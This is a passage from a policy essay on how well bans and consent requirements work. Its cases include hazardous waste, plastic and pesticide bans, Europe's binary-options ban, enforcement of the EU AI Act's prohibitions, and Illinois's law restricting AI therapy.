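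They therefore added two sets of controls. Country-year controls give every exporter and every importer its own baseline in each year. These absorb anything that affects a country's waste trade as a whole, such as a recession, a new environmental law or higher recycling costs. The analysis then compares routes, for example whether Germany sent less waste to poorer countries relative to what it sent to rich ones in the same year.

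Country-pair controls add a separate baseline for each route, such as Germany to India. They account for whatever stays constant on that route, including distance, colonial ties and long-standing business links. With both sets of controls, a fall in shipments on a route after ratification counts as an effect of the ban only if it is larger than the two countries' other trade would predict.

The table shows the estimated difference in shipments from rich to poorer countries when one side had ratified the ban, compared with other routes. An asterisk marks statistically significant estimates.

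| Controls | Exporter ratified: all waste | Exporter ratified: most toxic | Importer ratified: all waste | Importer ratified: most toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year, plus basic facts such as GDP and distance | −33%* | −59%* | −13% | −41%* |
| Country-year | −33%* | −35%* | +13% | −32% |
| Country-year and country-pair | +2% | −12% | +14% | −44%* |

Exporters that ratified the ban sent less waste to poorer countries, but they had also sent less on those routes before ratifying. The effect disappears when the analysis gives each route its own baseline. For all waste, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of 20%, so a large reduction is unlikely. For the most toxic waste, it runs from a fall of a third to a rise of 17%, so the ban may have had a useful effect that the study could not detect.

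The consent procedure did no better. Joining the Convention had no measurable effect on total waste shipments between two countries, and shipments of the most toxic waste were almost 50% larger once both had joined. The critics had predicted this increase, though Kellenberg and Levinson point out that it may have been intended, since the treaty allows trade between members, who monitor it, and restricts trade with non-members.

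The only clear reduction was in imports by poorer countries that ratified the ban. They took 44% less of the most toxic waste from rich countries, even though the amendment places no obligations on importers. This is the only significant result among the six estimates of the ban's effect with full controls, and its margin of error runs from 12% to 67%, so it is only suggestive. Kellenberg and Levinson interpret it as countries acting in their own interest, and wonder why countries would need a treaty to do so.

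They also checked whether exporters evaded the ban by sending waste through rich countries that had not ratified it. Exporters that ratified did send more of their waste to such countries, but they had always done so, and the share fell over time. When a larger share of these countries' waste imports came from exporters that had ratified, they did not send more waste on to poorer countries.

The study could have missed a real effect because of limits in its data. Customs codes do not match the treaty's definition of hazardous waste. A crushed car counts as scrap metal whether or not its oil and antifreeze have been drained, but the treaty treats it as hazardous only if they haven't. The study also left out pairs of countries in years when they traded no waste, so if a ban stopped a flow completely, the route would drop out of the data instead of counting as a success. Smuggled waste may not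 appear in the records.

### China closes its ports to plastic waste

In 2018 China banned imports of plastic waste. China's share of world plastic waste imports fell from over 50% in 2016 to less than 1% in 2018, according to Li (2025), in *Environmental impacts of the global plastic waste trade*. World imports fell from 12.83 million tonnes in 2017 to 7.27 million in 2018.

That is a fall of 43%, although Li rounds it to 45%. A 2021 study by Wen and colleagues found a similar fall of 45.5%, comparing 2018 with a baseline of 2008 to 2016. Measured from the peak of 16.51 million tonnes in 2016, the fall was 56%. All these figures are uncertain, because importing countries reported 16.51 million tonnes in 2016 while exporting countries reported only 11.31 million.

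Exporters redirected some of the waste to Malaysia, Turkey, Indonesia and Vietnam, but other countries did not take over China's whole share. Li's figures imply that importers other than China took about 7.8 million tonnes in 2016 and 7.2 million in 2018, so decreases in some countries outweighed increases in others. Since 2019 the world total has stayed at 5 to 6 million tonnes a year.

No comparison group exists for China's ban, but China's share of the market collapsed so quickly that another cause is hard to imagine. China could act alone, at its own ports, on more than half of the world's trade, while the Ban Amendment depended on dozens of exporting governments, and some of the largest never joined. China's customs officers also had an easier job (a lower K, in Glaeser and Shleifer's terms), because they had to recognise plastic waste, whereas an officer enforcing the amendment may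 have to find out whether a load of scrap is contaminated.

It is less clear whether the environment gained as much as the trade figures suggest, because exporting countries still had to deal with the waste they kept. Wen and colleagues modelled the effects and found less harm on four measures, including fine particles and freshwater toxicity. But they assumed that Southeast Asian countries recycle imported plastic at the same low rates as their domestic plastic waste, 10% to 40%. Li objects that imported plastic is usually sorted already, and that importers pay for it and would lose money if they dumped most of it. If Li is right, China's ban stopped more useful recycling than Wen and colleagues assumed.

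### Consent for mixed plastic

Since 2021, the Basel Convention has required exporters of mixed plastic waste to get the importing country's prior informed consent. Plastic waste that is sorted by type, almost free of contamination and going to be recycled is exempt.

Trade routes changed afterwards. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits* compares plastic waste trade among 21 countries in 2019–20 and 2021–22. The share that stayed among the selected EU and other OECD countries rose from 59% to 71%. The climate benefit of the trade grew by only 2% and the energy benefit by only 5%. Even these changes cannot all be attributed to consent, because in 2021 the EU also banned exports of mixed plastic waste to countries outside the OECD.

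Exporters can avoid the consent procedure by declaring a dirty load as clean. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2026), a campaign group that wants to abolish the exemption for clean plastic waste, reports that this exemption has become the main route for plastic waste exports. The treaty sets no numerical limit for "almost free" of contamination, and customs officers physically inspect only about 2% of sea containers worldwide.

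The group obtained records from Dutch, Irish and British authorities in which 41% of shipments were misdeclared and 56% lacked proper notification or the importing country's consent. These are probably percentages of the illegal shipments that inspectors caught, not of the whole trade. The group writes about them as shares of shipments in general, but its chart of the records lists reasons why shipments were illegal. Inspectors mostly catch the obvious cases, such as loads that smell of food waste, so the records are weak evidence of how common milder contamination is.

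In many of these cases nobody asked the importing government for consent, so the cases do not show that governments judged requests badly. The screening rate of a consent requirement depends on how many harmful uses reach the person who decides. Requiring consent for all plastic waste would remove the incentive to call a dirty load clean, but exporters could still hide plastic in other goods. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites an estimate that plastic waste exports are 1.6 to 2.4 times the official figure once textiles, contaminated paper bales and rubber are included.

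### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

Pesticides were involved in a large share of suicides in Sri Lanka, and many farming families kept them at home. As with co-proxamol, the danger came later, when someone was in crisis, but here that person might not be the buyer. From 2008 the government phased out three highly hazardous products by cutting permitted imports by a third each year.

*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports that the national suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015. The rate of suicide by pesticide halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate for all other methods rose slightly, from 9.9 to 10.1.

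Substitution looks larger when measured against earlier trends. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from the trend before the bans, but only 495 fewer suicides overall, because the rate of suicide by other methods had stopped falling. The overall reduction is still substantial, and it is visible in total suicides, unlike in Britain after co-proxamol was withdrawn. Rice yields rose over the same period, so farmers do not seem to have lost much.

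Hospital records can be used to compare bans on very dangerous products with bans on less dangerous ones. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) followed 79,780 patients at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. After the first bans, the share of patients poisoned by pesticides who died fell by an estimated 67%, allowing for existing trends.

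The government later banned four much less toxic pesticides, effective 2015, for reasons unrelated to self-poisoning. Pesticides' share of poisonings did not fall, and the share of pesticide patients who died rose to an estimated 1.98 times its previous level (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.83). This was probably because more dangerous products replaced the banned ones.

The size of that increase is uncertain. The hospitals' figures imply that about 3.4% of pesticide patients died in 2012–14 and 4.9% in 2015–19, an increase of less than 50%. The near-doubling therefore depends on how the model adjusts for trends and seasons. Fewer hospitals took part after 2016, although an analysis using data only up to that year gave similar results. Because the bans were national, neither study had an unaffected comparison group.

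#### Locked storage instead of a ban

A less restrictive policy would let farmers keep their pesticides but help them lock the products away. *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of this approach in 180 Sri Lankan villages with 53,382 households. In half of the villages, households that farmed or used pesticides received a lockable container. Over three years there were 293 pesticide self-poisonings per 100,000 person-years in those villages and 318 in the others. After adjustment, the rate was 7% lower in the villages with containers, a difference that could easily be chance (the interval runs from 20% lower to 8% higher).

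After three years, only 53% of surveyed households in the villages with containers were locking pesticides away at least sometimes. But the containers worked no better in the first year, when more people appear to have used them, so lapsed use is not the whole explanation. Someone in the household also has to keep the key, and it is difficult to hide it from a relative for years.

This randomised trial is stronger evidence about storage than the hospital and police records are about bans. But locked storage was meant to prevent poisonings, while the bans mainly made them less likely to be fatal. An import ban also needs no daily effort from families, and a few importers are much easier to supervise than tens of thousands of households.

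### Who enforces the ban, and what it covers

The country importing hazardous waste has more to gain from enforcing a ban than the country exporting it, because the harm happens in the importing country. The exporting country gets rid of a problem and bears little of the harm. This may be why ratification by importers had a measurable effect and ratification by exporters did not. China and Sri Lanka both enforced their bans at their own borders, to protect their own people. A country that banned an AI system at home but let firms export it would similarly get rid of a problem and bear little of the harm.

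But a country that wants to enforce a rule also needs the means to do so. UN researchers cited by the Environmental Investigation Agency found that import bans on plastic had in some cases led to more illegal recycling plants and landfills in countries with weak enforcement. Poorer countries may therefore need exporters to enforce the rule too, even if exporters have less reason to do it well.

From 21 May 2026 the EU required consent for all plastic waste sent outside the bloc, and on 21 November it banned exports to non-OECD countries (European Commission, *New waste shipment regulation and DIWASS platform go live*, 2026). The ban lasts until at least 21 May 2029, after which those countries may apply to receive the waste again (European Commission, *EU bans plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries*, 2026). It is too early to know whether exporters will comply.

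From May 2027, the EU will ban exports of other non-hazardous waste to non-OECD countries unless the importing country has asked for the waste and shown that it can manage it safely. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens waste export rules* (2026) reports that 32 countries have applied. The importing country still has to agree, but the EU also checks whether it can do what it promises. This check addresses the weakness Krueger found in the original procedure, provided the EU examines the applications carefully.

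Even a well-enforced ban can leave more harm than there was before if people switch to something more dangerous. In the break-even test, the surviving share e_h can then exceed 1. Sri Lanka's second set of pesticide bans may be an example. A lawmaker therefore needs to know what people will use instead, and to ban the most dangerous products first. Sri Lanka had started with three of the most dangerous pesticides, and Noghrehchi and colleagues warn that the results might have been much worse if the bans had come in the opposite order.

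## Proving a violation and escaping a ban

A customs officer can often recognise a banned pesticide or a bale of plastic by sight, but an inspector of financial products or software usually has to rely on documents and tests. A firm that wants to continue a banned business can also rename the product, sell it to different customers or change its own address.

### What an inspector has to show

Under a consent requirement, an inspector may have to answer three questions about each person:

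1. *Does a record of consent exist?* The firm can either produce one or it can't.
2. *Is the record genuine?* It has to come from the right person and date from before the use began. A tick in a database proves little if the firm's own staff could have added it.
3. *Was the consent valid?* This depends on what the firm told the person and what would have happened if they had refused.

Under a ban, the inspector has to show that the use took place and that it falls within the definition. The definition in Europe's ban on selling binary options to retail investors makes this fairly easy. A binary option is a bet on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the euro will be above a certain price at noon. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018), issued by the EU's financial markets regulator, defines it as a contract that can settle in cash, pays only when it closes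 or expires, and pays either a fixed amount or nothing. An inspector can check all of this by reading the contract, without asking any customer what they understood.

Violations of other bans are much harder to prove. To enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, an authority has to show the technique, its effect on people's behaviour and significant harm. That could take more work than checking a consent form. A ban lowers K, the cost of finding a breach, only if it defines the banned use by things an inspector can observe.

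### When a missing record counts against the firm

Lawmakers can also make a consent requirement easier to enforce by making firms prove that they obtained consent. Article 7 of the GDPR requires a firm that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. In the United States, the CFPB took a similar approach to overdraft opt-ins in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (2024), concluding that a bank can be in violation if it has no proof that a customer agreed to the fees. An enforcer could establish part of the case by showing that the bank charged a fee and lacked adequate records of an opt-in.

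In the earlier example, a conviction was worth 4 to an enforcer and proof in court cost 1. Suppose that finding out whether a customer really agreed costs 5, because someone has to interview the customer and the bank's staff, while asking the bank for the customer's form costs 0.5. If a missing form counts as evidence of a breach, the enforcer's total cost falls from 6 to 1.5, and enforcement becomes worthwhile.

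CFPB examiners found banks that had written opt-in procedures but could not show that staff had followed them for individual customers. The banks then began to keep records. The agency said it would accept as evidence a signed or initialled form, a recording of the phone call, or a dated electronic signature that nobody could alter. It did not say how many banks it had examined, so readers cannot calculate a compliance rate from its findings.

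Better records do little to show whether consent was valid. The CFPB cited earlier actions against Regions Bank and Atlantic Union Bank over failures to obtain consent, and others against TD Bank and TCF National Bank over opt-ins gained by deceptive or abusive means. A bank that misleads its customers can still have a signed form from every one of them. Once all banks keep good records, an enforcer who wants to catch the misleading ones must again interview people, at a cost of 5.

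Treating a missing record as evidence can also hurt firms that did nothing wrong. Federal rules require banks to keep proof of compliance for only two years, and a customer may have opted in long before then. The CFPB argued that this time limit did not change what could be inferred from a missing record. *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, criticised the circular for adding to banks' record-keeping duties without the public consultation that a formal rule requires.

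The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the opt-in rule or the two-year duty to keep evidence. State attorneys general and other banking regulators also enforce these laws, and they can still argue in court that a missing record points to missing consent. But banks now have less reason to expect the CFPB to make that argument.

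### What audits can detect

Audits of online consent have found many violations, mostly of the kind that software can observe from outside. In 2020 Matte, Bielova and Santos tested 560 European websites whose banners used the advertising industry's common consent standard, and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them, such as recording consent before the visitor had made a choice. In 2021 Nguyen, Backes, Marnau and Stock tested 86,163 Android apps and found that 24,838 (29%) sent personal data to outside companies without prior consent.

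In these tests, at most 46% of the websites and 71% of the apps complied. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers could see whether data moved before a person agreed, but not whether those who agreed had understood the request. These results do not contradict the audit of cookie notices described earlier, which measured whether people lacked a direct way to refuse.

The EU's ban on profiling minors for advertising is no easier to audit. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forbids a platform from showing a user advertisements based on profiling with their personal data if the platform is reasonably certain the user is a minor. An inspector can see the advertisement, but not why the platform chose it or what the platform knew about the user's age.

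An auditor can use test accounts to gather some of the evidence needed to prove a violation. The auditor might set up two accounts that both state an age of 15, then use one to watch football videos and the other to watch make-up tutorials. If the platform then shows the first account more advertisements for football boots, it may be profiling, or it may just be matching each advertisement to the video playing at that moment, which the law allows. To tell which, the auditor has to play the same video on both accounts after they have built up different histories.

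The Act defines an advertisement as content that a platform is paid to promote. This excludes a video that a brand pays an influencer directly to make, even though the platform's recommendation system may send it to the children most likely to watch it. A platform could therefore pass an audit of its paid advertisements while still showing children promotions chosen based on their behaviour.

### The enforcement record of Article 5

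The AI Act's prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, but authorities could do little to enforce them for the first 18 months. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules applied only from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the date as 2 August 2025. The dates probably differ because the Act's rules on fines took effect in August 2025 and its rules on market surveillance a year later. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

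Many member states were also slow to choose who would enforce the rules. Each had to name a market surveillance authority by August 2025. This authority can demand documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines, and it serves as the country's contact point. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. In May the Commission reported that countries were still designating their authorities.

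The Commission gained its own enforcement powers in August. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce the rules on prohibited practices. The office can request information, obtain access to models for testing and require a firm to correct a problem.

The Commission's first known enquiries were mostly about matters other than Article 5. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) covered incidents at AI laboratories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The closest thing to an Article 5 case was its questioning of Google, Apple and Meta about how "nudification" apps reached users through their platforms. *EU ban on AI nudification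 apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this questioning was already under way on 2 December, the day the ban on such apps took effect.

None of these enquiries had led to a publicly reported fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. The lack of fines is weak evidence about whether the bans work. Some firms may have withdrawn products or never launched them, which a list of fines would not show, and others may have carried on because nobody was checking. When the European Commission asked member states whether to change the list of prohibitions, they replied that they had too little practical experience to judge how effective it was.

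### Europe's ban on binary options

The ban on binary options has a much longer record, and the authorities that enforce it already licensed the firms that sold the options. ESMA announced the ban in March 2018 and applied it from 2 July. Each ban could last only three months, so ESMA renewed it three times while national regulators prepared permanent bans. The regulators adopted those between March 2019 and April 2020, according to the timeline in ESMA's *Product Intervention*.

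Two features of the options worried ESMA. Many sellers took the other side of the bet, so they gained when their customers lost. The options also ran for very short periods, which encouraged repeated trading that ESMA associated with addiction.

ESMA soon narrowed the ban. From October 2018 it exempted options that lasted at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and gave the seller no stake in the outcome. The German regulator had received no investor complaints about one product of this type. ESMA also exempted options that could not pay back less than the customer had paid. These exemptions preserved some good uses, and an inspector could still check them mainly from the product's documents.

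In a review of the ban's effects, ESMA (2020) reported that the EU in general no longer had an authorised market in binary options for retail clients. National regulators had found only a limited number of breaches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forecast that its own permanent ban could save consumers up to £17 million a year. Neither these findings nor the forecast covers sales by unlicensed firms.

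#### Customers who became professionals

The ban protects only retail clients, but a retail client can ask a firm in writing to be treated as a professional and give up the protection. EU law requires the client to meet at least two of three tests: frequent trading in large amounts, a portfolio of more than €500,000, and at least a year of relevant work in finance. In effect, the ban becomes a consent requirement for clients who qualify, and the firm that checks whether they qualify profits from approving them.

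In July 2018, the first month of the ban, national regulators saw what ESMA called a "slight increase" in clients with this status from a year earlier. ESMA said there were few of them compared with the number of retail clients before the ban, but published no figures.

The number of clients may understate how much business survived, because professionals tend to trade more. If 5% of clients each traded 20 times as much as each of the others, they would account for just over half of all trading. DLA Piper's *Europe-wide ban on ‘risky’ binary options* (2018) reports that IG, a broker that sold a related product called a contract for difference, believed that clients who had chosen professional status brought in over half of its UK and EU revenue. IG described its clients as mostly sophisticated traders, so professionals probably brought in a smaller share of revenue at other firms.

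A contract for difference, or CFD, lets a customer bet on a change in an asset's price without owning the asset. The bet can be many times larger than the customer's deposit, which multiplies both gains and losses. ESMA restricted CFDs in 2018 instead of banning them, but the restrictions also protected only retail clients. Some sellers then advertised professional status to those clients.

ESMA (2019) gave examples of firms' slogans, including "Enjoy higher leverage as a Pro". It told firms not to encourage or pressure anyone to apply for professional status, and counted even a plain comparison of the limits for retail and professional clients as encouragement. Firms also had to assess whether each client understood the risks, rather than accept everyone who met two of the tests. American banks had promoted the overdraft opt-in much as these firms promoted professional status.

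#### Sellers outside the EU

A firm outside the EU without a European licence may serve a European client only if the client approaches it entirely on their own initiative. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2019/509* (2019) records that when ESMA renewed the ban for the last time, it knew some foreign firms were actively approaching EU clients anyway. By then, national regulators had found limited breaches, but there was also an offshore trade of unknown size.

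Some licensed firms helped their clients switch to companies outside the EU. ESMA described practices that mainly concerned CFDs, but a seller of binary options could use them too. Some groups compared the EU limits with the higher limits at a sister company abroad, or automatically redirected European visitors to that company's website. Foreign companies bought advertisements aimed at people with European internet addresses. ESMA suggested instead using a pop-up to send European visitors back to the EU firm's website.

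ESMA's decisions also prohibited anyone from "knowingly and intentionally" taking part in activities that get around the measures. This clause covers conduct outside the product definition, but the regulator must prove what someone knew and intended, which a simple ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

In 2019 ESMA asked for evidence of the measures' effects. Several of the ten respondents reported that retail clients were trading more with unregulated or non-EU sellers of CFDs. Eight of the ten were firms or industry associations that might benefit from looser rules, and the replies don't reliably measure how much business moved.

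One advantage of a complete ban is that it makes it easier to warn consumers about foreign sellers. After Britain's ban, the FCA could tell consumers that any firm offering them binary options was likely to be a scam. It can't give such simple advice about CFDs, because licensed firms still sell them and customers have to check whether a seller is licensed.

#### Prediction markets under an old definition

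Relabelling means selling a banned product under another name. When *prediction markets* became popular, ESMA had to decide how the ban applied to a product that looked new. These markets are exchanges where people trade "event contracts", which pay a fixed sum only if a specified event happens. Katten's *Predictable* cites an estimate that worldwide trading exceeds $21.4 billion a month, much of it on American platforms.

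ESMA's *On the application of the national product intervention measures on binary options*, published on 3 July 2026, states that a product's commercial name is "irrelevant" and that event contracts that count as financial instruments fall under the national bans. Adding interest to the customer's stake makes no difference. The statement is a supervisor's reminder of existing law, which a court could still read differently.

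Only some event contracts count as financial instruments, because EU law lists the subjects that a derivative can be based on, including currencies, commodities and official economic statistics. A contract on next month's inflation rate would probably fall under the ban, while one on a football match probably would not. However, ESMA notes that national gambling laws may cover contracts outside the list. Finance Magnates' *Europe Has No Licensed Prediction Markets. ESMA Just Raised the Entry Bar* reports that Spain used its gambling law in May 2026 to temporarily block the platforms Kalshi and Polymarket.

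The growth of American prediction markets is weak evidence of how often firms relabel products, because these markets did not arise to avoid a European ban. They are more useful as a test of the 2018 definition, which described how the contract pays out. Eight years later, regulators could apply it unchanged to a product with another name. A definition based on sellers' product names would not have covered it.

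Broad definitions can catch harmless products too. Industry respondents complained to ESMA that issuers of some listed securities had received conflicting legal advice about whether the ban applied, and had treated similar products differently. The respondents asked for examples of what a future ban would not cover, and ESMA welcomed the idea.

#### Customers who switched products

A close substitute falls outside the definition whatever it is called, so a regulator has to wait for evidence of harm or write another rule. Within three months of the ban, ESMA noticed that firms were starting to offer other speculative products. Respondents to its 2019 consultation also described sellers repackaging CFDs in a different legal form, and some saw clients move to other products that multiply gains and losses.

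One of these products was the turbo, a security that lets investors bet on a rise or fall in the price of a share, index or currency. Turbos existed before the ban, so not all of their sales were a reaction to it. The Dutch regulator proposed restrictions on them in 2021 and the German one in 2025, according to ESMA's timeline. If substitution partly prompted these restrictions, regulators took three to seven years to respond to it.

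Limiting a product's most dangerous features can give customers less reason to switch. Under ESMA's rules for CFDs, retail clients could still take positions of up to 30 times their deposit in major currencies, but only twice their deposit in cryptocurrencies. Sellers had to close losing positions at a set point, and no client could lose more than the money in the account. Sellers also had to publish the share of their retail accounts that lost money.

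After the rules took effect, ESMA reports, clients' average costs fell significantly and fewer accounts went into debt. The share of profitable accounts stayed about the same. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because market conditions also changed and some of the heaviest traders may have switched to professional status or foreign firms. Still, it suggests that customers lost less on a product that remained legal. The ban on binary options left regulators with no lawful retail trade to measure.

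### The same routes around an AI ban

Firms that sell AI systems can also use most of these routes. Relabelling may be easier for them, because the same general-purpose model can draft letters, summarise meetings and guess whether an employee is angry. If a ban depends on purpose, an inspector who finds the model on a company's computers learns very little about whether the company is breaking the ban. A firm can also relabel emotion recognition as "service quality analysis" by changing only the wording of the contract.

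The AI Act's new rule on sexual images shows how a definition can make some violations easier to prove. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by European digital rights groups, distinguishes three situations that the rule covers:

- *The provider intended the system to make such images.* An inspector can look for this intention in advertisements, product descriptions and the way the app works.
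- *The system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them because it lacks adequate safeguards.* An inspector can test this by running the system repeatedly, whatever the provider claims it is for.
- *A deployer deliberately uses a system to make them.* An inspector needs evidence about that deployer, such as stored requests or images.

An inspector can test what an AI system does, much as they can read a binary option's terms to check that it pays either a fixed amount or nothing. But almost any capable model will fail if someone tries hard enough to defeat its safeguards. EDRi's analysis argues that a provider should not be liable just because other people can misuse or adapt its system. It warns that providers would otherwise block lawful material, including sexual health information and consensual adult content. The inspector therefore also has to judge whether the safeguards were adequate,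 which is harder than checking a contract's terms.

Firms may also be able to reclassify the system or its user. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system is used in a high-risk area can decide for itself that the system is not high-risk. The 2026 amendments kept the duty to register such systems, but according to EDRi the provider no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. These rules are separate from the bans in Article 5, but like professional status in finance, they rely on the seller's judgment. A ban with an exception for doctors, researchers or safety purposes would have the same weakness if the seller alone decided who qualified.

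#### Models that anyone can download

An offshore seller of binary options needs a website, advertisements and a way to take payments, and authorities can try to block each of them. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, doesn't depend on a continuing seller, because existing copies still work even if the developer withdraws it. Much of the banned use may therefore continue even if every company obeys the ban.

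The AI Act exempts much open-source AI from its duties, but not systems that fall under Article 5. Authorities can therefore act against a firm that publishes a banned system, or an organisation that builds one from a downloaded model and uses it. Someone who runs a banned system at home for personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so any penalty has to come from other laws, such as criminal law. This suggests that open weights will weaken bans on private individuals' use more than bans on use by employers, schools and police forces, which have addresses, budgets and staff who can report them.

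Lawmakers also need a way to respond when firms switch to a practice outside the list. National financial regulators can ban a product themselves, even before anyone has sold it, but changing Article 5 takes new legislation. The Commission reviews the list every year, and in its first review, most of the member states at the main consultation meeting saw no need for changes. Two months after that report, the EU added the bans on sexual images and child abuse material through a separate law. EDRi criticised this route for bypassing the review and proper public consultation. The slower procedure gives people who would lose good uses more chance to object, but it also gives sellers of substitutes more time.

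#### Exporting what the EU bans

Article 5 bans placing a prohibited system on the EU market, or putting it into service or using it there. It does not stop a European company from building such a system and selling it elsewhere. EDRi and its partners call on lawmakers to close this gap, arguing that it lets companies profit from human rights violations abroad.

The gap is hard to reconcile with the EU's reasons for the bans. The European Commission describes the prohibited practices as violating fundamental rights "by their inherent nature", and a social scoring system is no less harmful when the people it scores live outside the EU. Letting other countries decide for themselves would make more sense if the EU had based the bans on local conditions, such as a shortage of inspectors.

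An export ban would prevent less harm if buyers could get an equivalent system from a company in another country. It would prevent more where European firms have few competitors, or where customers depend on them for updates and maintenance. Violations would also be easier to prove when a system was built for a banned use. A contract for a system designed to sort people by religion would be on file in Europe, but if a customer used a general-purpose model to do the same, most of the evidence would be abroad. As with hazardous waste, the importing country has the stronger reason to enforce a ban, but the exporting country may hold the only records that prove a violation.

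## What a ban costs when adults want the service: the case of AI therapy

Even a ban that nobody could evade would take the service away from adults who understood and wanted it. AI therapy, in which a chatbot counsels or treats people with mental health problems, is a good test of how much that loss matters. Someone who tells a chatbot about their panic attacks has usually chosen to do so and bears most of the consequences, whereas Ben, in the earlier example, lost his privacy through somebody else's sale. The case for relying on consent is therefore stronger here than in most of the cases so far.

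### Why the choice might belong to the client

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may restrain adults to protect others, but not for their own good. Flanigan (2017) applies this to medicine in *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. Patients may already refuse a treatment that would save their lives, because doctors must respect their decisions about their own bodies. Flanigan argues that the same respect should let them take a drug that no doctor has prescribed. By that reasoning, adults who may decline therapy should also be allowed to get it from a machine.

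Conly (2013) replies in *Against Autonomy* that people often act in ways that defeat their own goals, as people who want long lives do when they smoke. She sees little disrespect in a ban that helps people reach goals they already have. But applying her argument to AI therapy requires evidence that using it defeats users' own goals, and the results of therapy chatbot trials partly suggest the opposite.

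Mill's own exceptions are a bigger problem for those who prefer consent to a ban. He would let an adult who knew the danger cross an unsafe bridge, but not a child or someone delirious or too agitated to think. Some people who turn to a therapy chatbot are in that state, and the company cannot identify them from a ticked consent box.

A ban also does the most harm where people have few alternatives. Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, calls this a "double bind" because, if poverty drives people to sell something, forbidding the sale removes that option but leaves them poor. Banning AI therapy where therapists are scarce similarly removes an option but leaves the shortage. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla, who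 wrote the bill, used the figure to explain why people use chatbots, but it also suggests how many people might have no therapist to turn to instead.

Industry groups argue that broad bans remove good uses along with bad ones. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, said an earlier California bill on chatbots for minors threatened access to crisis response and treatment, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. TechNet's members sell chatbots, so its claim alone is weak evidence of the benefits.

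A permanent ban also locks in a judgement that later evidence may show to be wrong. Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that laws with an end date let legislators act under uncertainty and then use what they learn. This matters more when the product changes every few months, because evidence of its harms and benefits goes out of date.

### Illinois: a ban and a consent requirement in one statute

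Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The client's agreement makes no difference. The professional may not let AI do any of the following:

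- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

AI may still do administrative work, such as scheduling appointments, processing bills and insurance claims, and drafting messages about logistics. It may also provide what the Act calls "supplementary support", which includes preparing therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track progress, and finding referrals. The professional remains fully responsible for this work.

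The Act requires the client's consent only when AI gives supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The client must first be told in writing that the therapist will use AI and for what purpose, and must then agree in writing. The Act defines consent much as the GDPR does, and the client can withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count. So a therapist who records a session for software to summarise needs consent, but one who uses AI to tidy up typed notes apparently does not.

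Consent makes sense here because the client can understand a single stated purpose and the therapist can correct a bad summary. When a client talks to a chatbot, no professional is there to catch a mistake.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. An adult in Illinois may therefore seek help for depression from an unlicensed volunteer, but not from software sold as treatment. Supporters of the ban could answer that a volunteer helps only a few people at a time and is not allowed to provide clinical treatment.

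It is less clear whether the Act covers general-purpose chatbots. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or "improve" someone's mental health, which could cover a great deal. But the Associated Press reported in 2025 that the new state laws did not cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for therapy although their makers do not market them for it. It also found that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, and that one company now called its chatbot a self-care tool instead of a therapist.

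Violators face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Both chambers passed the Act unanimously, according to Southern Illinois Now. The announcement quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) gave the law's aims as protecting patients and "protecting the jobs" of behavioural health providers. Calabresi and Melamed warned that a prohibition's real purpose may be to enrich one group. The interest in jobs is a reason to check the safety argument against evidence from people with no stake in it, though it does not make the argument wrong.

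### What other states chose

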